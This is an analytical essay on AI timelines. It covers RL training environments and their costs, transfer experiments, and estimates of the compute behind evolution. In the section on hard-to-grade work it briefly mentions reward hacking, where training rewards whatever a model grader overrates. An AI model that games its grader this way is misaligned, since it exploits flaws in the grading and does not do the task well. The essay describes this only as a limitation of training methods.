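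### How training on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks turns this idea into a continuous process. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. Developers give the model the faulty program, an instruction and a set of permitted actions, such as reading files and running commands. The model makes several separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A grader, here a set of automatic tests, scores each attempt 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't.

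A common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here *r* is the attempt's score and *A* is its advantage. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the words and actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It then does the same with other tasks.

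If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and training on text usually, but not always, provides one. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tried to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model in SciWorld, a text simulation of a school science laboratory. Its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first. In Ngo's terms, the environment's path was blocked until the model was trained on a different kind of data.

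### The market for environments

For a report published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments. Early environments consisted mostly of mathematics and coding problems. By early 2026, demand was growing for environments that simulate office work, and companies were building replicas of Airbnb, Excel, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal in which a model could practise tasks such as finding a cheap apartment or making a pivot table. Each replica may support hundreds of tasks.

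Many kinds of company build training environments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 start-ups that do so. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, also sell environments, and the AI laboratories have their own teams. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products best. For example, Anthropic has worked with Benchling on biology tasks. New companies were still finding investors in the second half of 2026. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

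| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation used on one task | $2,400 |

The figure for computation comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They assumed that one attempt at a task would soon take 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million. At 64 attempts per task, that is $480, or $2,400 over five training runs. They concluded that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars for a good task, since a bad one wastes more money on computation than it saves. Erdil and colleagues have a financial interest in this conclusion because they run a company that sells environments, but the prices that Barber and Denain heard about are not far below what they recommend.

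Estimates of total spending vary much more. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* describes Anthropic as the largest buyer but puts its spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be right, because a company may spend less than it discusses spending, and Wing VC counted only some outside vendors. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it had no obvious reason to understate the market's size.

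Even $1 billion a year on environments would be a small part of a laboratory's budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's spending for the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 6 percent of Anthropic's yearly spending on computation and infrastructure.

### Scarce, or for sale

This spending could be evidence that Ngo was right about the bottleneck. He had asked whether researchers with 10,000 times more computation would know what to train on. Barber and Denain now describe creating environments as a key bottleneck, and warn that more computation would largely be wasted without good tasks. But 35 companies sell environments, which could instead mean that they aren't very scarce.

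Whether money can increase the supply of data and environments matters more than how much is spent. Villalobos and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on computation than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That reversal hasn't happened, so either environments are less of a constraint than people in the business think, or more money wouldn't buy many more good ones. Barber and Denain's interviews somewhat support the second explanation. Vendors could find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work, and one laboratory researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites. But these are ordinary problems of a young industry, whereas Ngo's concern was that nobody would know what to build.

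Buying environments one job at a time could produce HLMI even if the hard paths hypothesis were true, because the definition allows a thousand specialised programs that together cover human work. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of non-physical work and each needs 10,000 tasks at $1,000 per task. The tasks would cost $10 billion, and the computation to train on them would cost another $24 billion, at $2,400 per task. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, so several companies could afford this over a few years. The numbers of jobs and tasks are invented, but the plan would be unaffordable only if they were too low by a factor of 100 or more.

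This plan would fail for jobs that nobody can turn into training tasks in advance. A scientist or founder has to handle situations that no vendor has thought of, so a model doing that work needs skills that transfer.

### Experiments on transfer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using GRPO and up to 5,000 problems from each field. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. They tested each version in all four fields. The table gives the gains in percentage points and *T* calculated from them.

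| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 0.28 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 0.62 |

The model improved at mathematics whichever training set it practised on. Training on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers helped almost as much as training on mathematics. Mathematics training helped much less with logic, raising the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training. The puzzles were the most varied training set and had the highest ratio. This fits Gwern's view that variety encourages general skills, but four training sets are too few to establish that.

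Yang and colleagues suspect that the explanation is Qwen3's training text, which probably contained a great deal of mathematics and very few puzzles of these kinds. If so, the model had already learned the mathematical skill from text, and almost any practice at reasoning brought it out, rather than the skill transferring from logic to mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same pattern. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed their own data. Scores on harder tests in mathematics and code also improved less than scores on easy ones.

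Some of the transfer may be less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science test, which has four options per question. The model began at about 10 percent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic it scored about 20 percent, still no better than guessing, and those gains may mean only that it had learned to finish its answers properly.

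The results were worse when models had to act rather than answer questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a grid world.

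| Model | Average gain in the trained environment | Average gain in the others | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |

The individual results behind these averages varied widely. Training on search raised the larger model's score in the shop by 18 points, but training in the grid world lowered it by 18. Skills transferred very well within one environment. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17 to 78 percent. Xi and colleagues also found that a model could train in several environments one after another and forget little of what it had learned earlier.

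These ratios probably understate how much general skill the models acquired. Each environment has its own commands, and much of the gain in the trained environment may come from learning those commands. New employees also have to learn the office software before they can do anything useful, but they usually manage this within days, and the HLMI definition requires machines to learn new work quickly too.

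Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and found in early experiments that as its scores rose in the training environment, they fell in unseen ones. They then tried to work out which training environments lower those other scores least. Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model for SciWorld better than a simulated household did, although the household tasks are far more like SciWorld's. Performance in unseen environments seemed to depend on how much information the model had to process at each step of training and how hard it was to plan ahead. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. To test the effect of the amount of information, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, and its performance in other environments improved.

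Ngo thought it would be very difficult to work out which features of an environment lead to general skills, and these experiments are a small start. They also suggest that laboratories may be paying for the wrong thing. Realism is the expensive part of a $300,000 copy of Slack, but it was not the main influence on transfer in these experiments.

Training on many environments at once gives better results than training on one. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a model's scores on two outside tests of tool use rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points after it practised on about 2,000 machine-made tasks that involved calling software tools in the right order. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes environments that a program generates from problems with known solutions. A model trained in them gained an average of 0.56 on new tasks of the kinds it had practised, with smaller average gains of 0.24 and 0.16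 on two groups of very different tasks. It also did better at running a simulated shop and planning trips, which were not part of its training.

Training in one field seems to help in others mainly by teaching working habits, such as making a plan, using a tool and checking the result. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems also improved on questions about physics, business and philosophy. But habits that help in one field can hurt performance in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised a model's puzzle score from 9 to 24 percent but made it worse at coding.

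The controlled experiments all used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Laboratories train much larger models on far more environments, and either difference could increase transfer. The ratio barely changed between Xi and colleagues' two models, but that is a narrow range to extrapolate from. Barber and Denain's interviews provide a little evidence from larger models. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and an interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

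### Work that is hard to grade

All of these experiments used tasks that a program could score, but much professional work has no automated test. Even in coding, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out, some programs are much better designed than others that pass the same tests. Training a model only to pass tests does not reward the better design.

Developers can ask a second model to grade the work against a list of criteria. This can succeed if judging is easier than doing, and Patel's believer argued that it often is, since GPT-4 could explain what was wrong with an answer better than it could produce a right one. But the training will also reward whatever the grader overrates, a form of reward hacking. Judging also isn't always easier than doing. An experienced investor can spot a hopeless business plan but can't reliably say which of two good ones will make money. Bengio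 and colleagues call the use of trained verifiers in such fields largely theoretical.

The time training takes is a separate problem. A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked whether training a model to do a month's work would require an environment that lasts a month, and doubted that anyone could simulate the people and surroundings that most jobs involve. One guess in the comments there is that laboratories want about 100 successive rounds of training. If each round lasted a month, training would take more than eight years. Running more attempts in parallel wouldn't help, because each round starts from the results of the one before.

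This calculation applies only if the month is spent waiting. A task that takes a person a month of typing and thinking may take a model a few hours. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. The work was long but easy to grade, since the new program should do what the old one did. A drug trial takes years however fast the researchers think, because they have to wait to see whether patients recover. The results of a marketing campaign, a new school curriculum or a company reorganisation also take time to appear. Genewein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where feedback is sparse, slow and noisy.

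Developers can work around some of this. They can ask a model to predict the results of old trials or the fate of old companies and check its answers against the records, although the records show only what followed the decisions people made, not what would have followed from other decisions. They can also hope that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones, as it does for people, who can learn to manage a company without first running a thousand of them. Xi and colleagues' result on easy and hard shopping tasks is encouraging, but those tasks took at most 10 steps in training, and going from 10 steps to a year's work is a far greater leap than going from easy shopping tasks to hard ones.

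### Which version survives

The version of the hard paths hypothesis that most worried Ngo has lost much of its support. He thought developers might have to discover which features of human evolution produced general intelligence and then rebuild them, but developers have obtained broad ability from text without knowing which features those were.

A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence well: a model trained in an environment built for one kind of work mostly learns that kind of work, and what transfer occurs tends to be strongest in areas the model has already learned about from text. This no longer looks like a barrier to HLMI for work that is easy to grade, because developers can buy or generate the environments they need and train one model on all of them.

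The hypothesis remains a serious obstacle for work that people rarely describe in writing and can't grade within a reasonable time. The MTAIR model gives suitable data a single arrival date, but the date is likely to differ between kinds of work. The data already exists for software but may be many years away for managing a large organisation. HLMI requires almost all of these kinds of work, so its date depends on the slowest large category. If models that practise mainly on short, checkable tasks become good at running projects for months, that category will need no special data and most of the case for the hypothesis will be gone. If their scores on checkable tasks keep rising while their performance on long projects stays flat, the sceptics about data will have been right about the part of human work that is hardest to replace.

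## The evolutionary anchor and its modifications

Even if suitable data exists, a sceptic can argue that learning from it would take more computation than anyone will ever be able to buy. This argument usually starts from the evolutionary anchor, the computation that all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans.

### The calculation

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the total rate of computation of all animals alive at a typical moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶.

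For the rate she used nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. The total is then

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Including larger brains would not have changed the result much. Seven billion humans perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second at Carlsmith's rate, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and few or no humans existed for nearly all of the period. She thought the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same throughout.

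In one place she gives the period as a billion years, which is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds and would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴¹. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of worms, which alone spans two orders of magnitude.

At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, evolution performed as much computation every 50 seconds as Grok 4's training run, the largest known. The whole anchor is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large as that run.

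### Counting neurons instead of animals

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, for a total of 10²⁴. They then multiplied this by ten to account for birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would require a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

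Those figures are computing speeds, so running for a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds) takes a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. But the low end doesn't follow from the stated inputs. Most of the range comes from how much detail a simulated neuron needs, and the least demanding neuron model mentioned uses about 1 FLOP per second.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
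|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of many neurons at once | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple single neuron | 10³ | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical currents | 10⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The bottom row matches their upper figure, but the top row is a thousand times their lower figure. With that corrected, their lowest estimate equals Cotra's for a billion years.

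The agreement is partly a coincidence, because one estimate counts worms and the other mostly counts insects. The MTAIR model multiplies the average number of neurons in the world by Carlsmith's figure of about 12,000 FLOP per second per neuron. For 10²⁵ neurons over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's.

That is probably too high. Many small insects have only a few thousand neurons, so 10²⁵ is a generous count. Carlsmith's figure is also based mainly on signals at synapses, and a human neuron has thousands of synapses while a nematode has 7,500 in its whole body. Still, insects could plausibly add a few orders of magnitude to a total based on worms, and 10⁴¹ is nearer the bottom of the reasonable range than the middle.

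### From a soft ceiling to a best estimate

Cotra gave the evolutionary hypothesis a weight of 10 percent and treated it as a soft upper bound on the computation required. If every cleverer approach failed, developers with as much computation as evolution used could still imitate evolution, so the requirement is probably no larger. She put the chance that this much computation would be enough, with 2020 methods, at about 90 percent. She could imagine someone defending 75 percent, but not 50.

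One of her reasons was that networks had already learned a lot from very little computation. AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution performed in a second, so if the two were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She also pointed out that few experts had considered a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP, and she thought they had little reason to be confident that it would fail.

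She believed that engineers could improve on natural selection fairly easily, but she didn't lower her estimate of 10⁴¹ to reflect this. She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on the others and wanted to keep the report simple. She also suspected that the estimate was too low in other ways. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Leaving out the improvements was a rough way to compensate. A lower estimate could also have fallen below 10³⁸, her median for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year, which would have been odd because the evolutionary hypothesis assumes a less efficient way of learning.

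Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends this use of the numbers in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. For that purpose, an estimate that errs on the high side does little harm.

The MTAIR model needs a best estimate. It treats artificial evolution as a separate route to HLMI, and a deliberately high figure would make that route look slower than anyone expects it to be. The model therefore includes corrections in both directions:

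*R* = (*N* + *W*) × (*L* / *S*) × *M*

*R* is the computation that deep learning would need, *N* is the computation that nervous systems performed, and *W* is the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. *L* is the luck factor, *S* is the speedup from running evolution on purpose, and *M* is the method factor. The calculation for artificial evolution leaves out *M*.

In the formula, *M* compares deep learning with evolution as engineers would run it, because the model has already divided by *S*. Someone who thinks gradient descent is a million times as efficient as natural selection, and that engineered evolution would be too, should set *S* to 10⁶ and *M* to 1. Entering 10⁻⁶ for *M* as well would count the same advantage twice.

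The formula also multiplies *W* by every other factor. Multiplying it by the luck factor makes sense, because if evolution usually needs a thousand Earths to produce intelligence, someone would have to simulate a thousand worlds. The multiplication makes less sense for a network that learns from text, which has no world to simulate. A large *W* would still raise the estimate for such a network unless the user lowered *M* to cancel it.

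### Where a speedup could come from

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence often doesn't. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems, and that the same lethal mutations keep appearing. Engineers could avoid most of this waste. This might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom find no good basis for choosing between these figures. They say the argument for artificial evolution depends on the size of this reduction, because even another century of Moore's law would not provide enough computing power to simply repeat evolution.

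The MTAIR model divides the speedup into three parts: a smaller population, fewer generations and less computation for each individual.

Food and space determine how many animals live on Earth, and that number may be far larger than an efficient search needs. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in 10¹² births. Among 10²¹ worms, it would occur a billion times in every generation, though a few times would be enough. Engineers could reduce the population to about 10¹² with little loss. Below that size, reducing the population further wouldn't reduce the number of births needed, because 10⁹ animals would take about 1,000 generations to produce the mutation.

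Engineers could reduce the number of generations needed by choosing parents according to a test of intelligence, much as breeders choose cattle for their milk. If natural selection hardly favoured intelligence before our recent ancestors, deliberate selection might skip most of the 600 million years. But strict selection pushes the population back up, because engineers who keep only the best one in a thousand have to create and test a thousand candidates for each parent.

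The third way to reduce computation is to run each individual for less time. An animal's brain works from birth to death, though only some of that time affects whether its genes spread. A simulated animal could run only long enough to be tested, and if intelligence doesn't require a body, engineers could also leave out the computation that controls one. However, a short test measures ability less accurately, so selection will more often pick the wrong parents and need more generations. It also can't measure how well an animal learns over several years.

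Because of these trade-offs, engineers would have to minimise the product of the three quantities rather than each one separately. Suppose they cut the population by a factor of 10⁹ and the computation per individual by 10³, but need 10⁶ times as many generations because the population is small and the tests are noisy. The speedup is then 10⁹ × 10³ / 10⁶ = 10⁶, while multiplying only the savings would give 10¹².

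All of this assumes that engineers can write a good test of intelligence. If animals can pass it with narrow tricks, stronger selection will produce those tricks faster. The hard paths hypothesis therefore affects the speedup as well as the supply of data, and a user who believes it strongly shouldn't also enter a very large *S*.

### Two illustrations

The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Both cases start from 10⁴¹ FLOP for brains and environment together.

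| Factor | Favourable case | Unfavourable case | Effect of changing only this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ times more |
| Speedup | 10⁶ | 10² | 10⁴ times more |
| Method | 10⁻⁶ | 10³ | 10⁹ times more |
| Computation required (FLOP) | 10²⁹ | 10⁴⁸ | 10¹⁹ times more |

In the favourable case, the estimate is 10⁴¹ × 1 / 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10²⁹, which is 200 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Evolution performed that much computation in less than three hours. In the unfavourable case, the estimate is 10⁴¹ × 10⁶ / 10² × 10³ = 10⁴⁸, which is 2 × 10²¹ times Grok 4's training computation.

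AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule at their peak. At that efficiency, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about three gigawatts for a year, which would be a very large but conceivable project. A run of 10⁴⁸ FLOP would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 250 billion years. Someone who believed the unfavourable values would therefore expect deep learning to fail unless better algorithms reduced the requirement enormously.

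The method factor accounts for nine of the 19 orders of magnitude between the two cases, more than luck (six) or speedup (four). It's also the only one of the three that could plausibly be far above or far below one, because luck can only raise the requirement and nobody would deliberately run evolution in a way that made it slower.

If we change only the method factor in the favourable case to 10³, the requirement becomes 10³⁸ FLOP. If we change only luck, it becomes 10³⁵ FLOP. Either change would put success out of reach for a long time.

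### What it costs to simulate a world

The most common objection is that brains don't develop in isolation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that anyone simulating evolution would have to compute what the neurons respond to as well as the neurons themselves. Even a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He suggests two very different standards for a simulated world, the video game Minecraft and a planet as detailed as the best simulations of the atmosphere.

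In a 2023 review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated a total for each example by multiplying the speed of the hardware the program needs by the length of evolutionary history. Minecraft runs on a machine capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which gives 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The atmospheric simulation used about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which gives 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both totals are less than a hundred-billionth of 10⁴¹, so adding them makes no practical difference.

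This result assumes that the simulation runs only one copy of the game, shared by every animal on Earth. That assumption deserves more attention than the hardware, because the result would change completely if the simulation needed more copies.

| Copies of a Minecraft-like world | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One for the whole planet | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One for every square of 10 by 10 metres | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |
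| One for every nematode | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |

If there is one copy of the environment for each square, simulating it takes a quarter as much computation as simulating the brains, which hardly affects the total. This rises to 50 million times as much if there is one copy for each nematode.

The MTAIR model calculates the computation required per animal. Earlier writers had assumed that brains would account for most of it, because a human brain performs far more computation than a detailed video game and people can act and cooperate within such games. That reasoning doesn't extend to a nematode, whose nervous system performs only about 10,000 FLOP per second. Simulating the wet soil around the worm could easily require more.

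But the 10²¹ nematodes could share simulated environments. On average, about 200 million of them would live in each 10-metre square, and one simulation of the soil there could serve them all. Engineers could also leave out most of the worms, or start with animals that have larger brains. The bottom row of the table is therefore a poor estimate of the compute a sensible project would use. It does show, as Sempere argues, that a faithful copy of evolution could require far more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

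Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a close copy of nature would be the best environment for evolving intelligence. They thought an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, instead of fast instincts or excellent eyesight. They also considered giving the simulated animals robot bodies, so that the physics wouldn't need to be simulated. But robots can't run faster than real time, and repeating the important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

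Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but they gave up after about 15 hours. They didn't know how fine the detail should be, how much of the planet to include or which periods to skip. They also noticed that a minimal world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is supposed to rest on what evolution actually used, not on a guess about what might have been enough.

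### Simulating every atom

The highest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose, which argues that Cotra's upper bound may be far too low. Evolution changes DNA, which affects behaviour through the chemistry of the whole organism, so a true upper bound would have to account for the molecules.

The calculation takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by 10⁶ to include other life and the environment, and allows 1 FLOP per second for each atom. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

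10¹⁰ × 10²⁸ × 10⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The post itself gives 10⁷⁰, but Ahuja and Schmidt treat that as a typing error.

10⁶⁰ FLOP is much too low an estimate of the compute needed for a molecular simulation. Such simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each simulated second takes about 10¹⁵ steps, and each step requires calculating the forces between atoms. Even at 1 FLOP per atom per step, the total would be 10⁷⁵ FLOP. The factor of 10⁶ for the rest of nature has no clear justification either.

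The figure is far too high as an estimate of what intelligence requires. Nearly all of that computation would track collisions between water molecules, and nobody has suggested that each molecule's exact path mattered. But the figure does show that the computation needed to simulate evolution has no natural limit, because it grows with the level of detail. An upper bound therefore needs an argument for how much detail is enough.

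### Limits from the Earth's energy

Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* avoids counting animals by treating the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least a certain amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, so that energy would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.

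Erdil then reduces this figure, as Ahuja and Schmidt report, for four reasons:

- one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy
- evolution used perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the energy available
- the Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than space

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10³⁶, which gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

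This is an estimate of how much information processing the Earth's energy could have supported in living things. It includes work that Cotra's calculation leaves out, such as computation inside cells that aren't neurons. But Ahuja and Schmidt point out that it doesn't limit how much computation a simulation would need, because a computer may use far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses. So 10⁴⁵ may be a reasonable ceiling for the computation evolution performed, but repeating it on chips could take more.

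They also tried to lower the upper bound. Most natural processes should turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do, so they replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Their best guesses were lower, between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

These figures depend on a further discount as well as the change in efficiency. A person uses about 100 watts and has a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Earth takes in 4 × 10³³ joules over a billion years, and converting all of it at that rate would give 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Reducing this to 2 × 10⁴⁰ requires dividing by a further factor of about two million. Much of that discount is defensible, because photosynthesis captures only around a thousandth of the sunlight and animals eat only part of what plants produce. But the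 size of the discount then determines the result, and estimating it requires estimating how much energy animals use, which is close to the counting that this approach was meant to avoid.

Their revision is also too small to matter much, because it lowers Cotra's figure by a factor of five or six, while the number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of 100. The more useful finding is that estimates based on energy and on nematodes give similar totals. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both use Carlsmith's approach to converting nervous activity into FLOP, and an error in that approach would affect both.

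### What evolution already had

Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, raised an unquantified objection. Rerunning evolution requires a space of possible brains to search, along with a world and simulated bodies to connect brains to it. Evolution could vary how neurons connect, how signals travel back as well as forward, how each cell responds to its inputs and how the wiring changes during an animal's life. The neural networks of 2020 varied in far fewer ways, and Lin thought researchers didn't know how to specify the larger space.

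She suggested that one could set an upper limit by calculating how much computation it would take to check every design in that space. This limit would be too high to be useful. Just 150 independent yes-or-no choices allow about 10⁴⁵ possible designs, and the human genome contains billions of bits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ creatures, each with a different design, would cover all the combinations of only about 130 yes-or-no choices.

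Evolution therefore can't have worked by trying everything. It succeeded because small changes to a genome often produced slightly better animals, which could then be improved again. Baum argued that earlier evolution had made this possible. In the roughly three billion years before the first neuron, life evolved a genetic code, cells that could specialise and a way of growing a body from one fertilised egg. These allowed a small mutation to lengthen a limb or enlarge part of a brain without destroying the rest.

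The evolutionary anchor starts with the first neurons, so it assumes that a workable genetic representation already exists. Engineers could spend 10⁴¹ FLOP on a badly chosen representation and make no progress because almost every mutation broke something. This problem is hard to express as a numerical factor, because a bad representation could cause anything from a small delay to total failure.

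A reasonable reply is that engineers don't have to discover a representation by chance, because they can borrow from biology or from networks that already train well. Deep learning also already uses one that works for a surprisingly wide range of tasks. If gradient descent can steadily improve a large network on images, games and text, its search space must have some of the same useful structure. The dispute about the method factor is partly about whether that structure extends all the way to HLMI.

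### Whether the anchor still bounds anything

10⁴¹ FLOP holds up fairly well as an estimate of the computation that nervous systems performed. Most alternative estimates lie between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a narrow range for this subject.

The evolutionary anchor is much weaker as a ceiling on what developers would need. The ceiling holds only if engineers can build an adequate world with little compute, start with something as easy to improve as a genome, and do not need any luck that evolution had. Cotra allowed for some of these assumptions to fail by assigning a 10 percent chance to a higher requirement, but the objections are a good reason to prefer the 25 percent that she also considered defensible.

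Cotra assigned a tenth of the probability in her forecast to this anchor, so a higher figure would affect only that tenth. It would matter much more to a sceptic who relies on the anchor.

Even so, the objections support such a sceptic less than their size suggests. They concern the compute needed to repeat evolution, which nobody building a language model is trying to do. Simulating an ocean could take 10⁶⁰ FLOP without adding to the compute needed to train on text. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from evolution's inefficiency and reduced the anchor's weight to 3 percent. A large requirement would apply to deep learning only if training ran into the same difficulties that evolution did, either because intelligence is extremely improbable under any kind of search or because gradient descent gets stuck.

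## Whether evolution was lucky

The evolutionary anchor is based on the computation behind a single evolutionary success. The size of the adjustment it needs for luck depends on whether Earth was typical of planets with simple animals or a rare exception.

### The premise that intelligence was easy to evolve

Shulman and Bostrom set out the optimistic argument from evolution as a chain of four premises:

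1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not very hard for evolution.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The first premise is well established, and they are willing to grant the last. The third depends on confidence in engineers, which must be based on something other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument, because clever researchers might solve even problems that defeat blind search. Another version replaces the third and fourth premises with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution, but it needs the second premise too.

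Two scenarios show what could be wrong with the argument from evolution. In the first, many simple designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the earliest nervous systems to brains like ours, so most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it.

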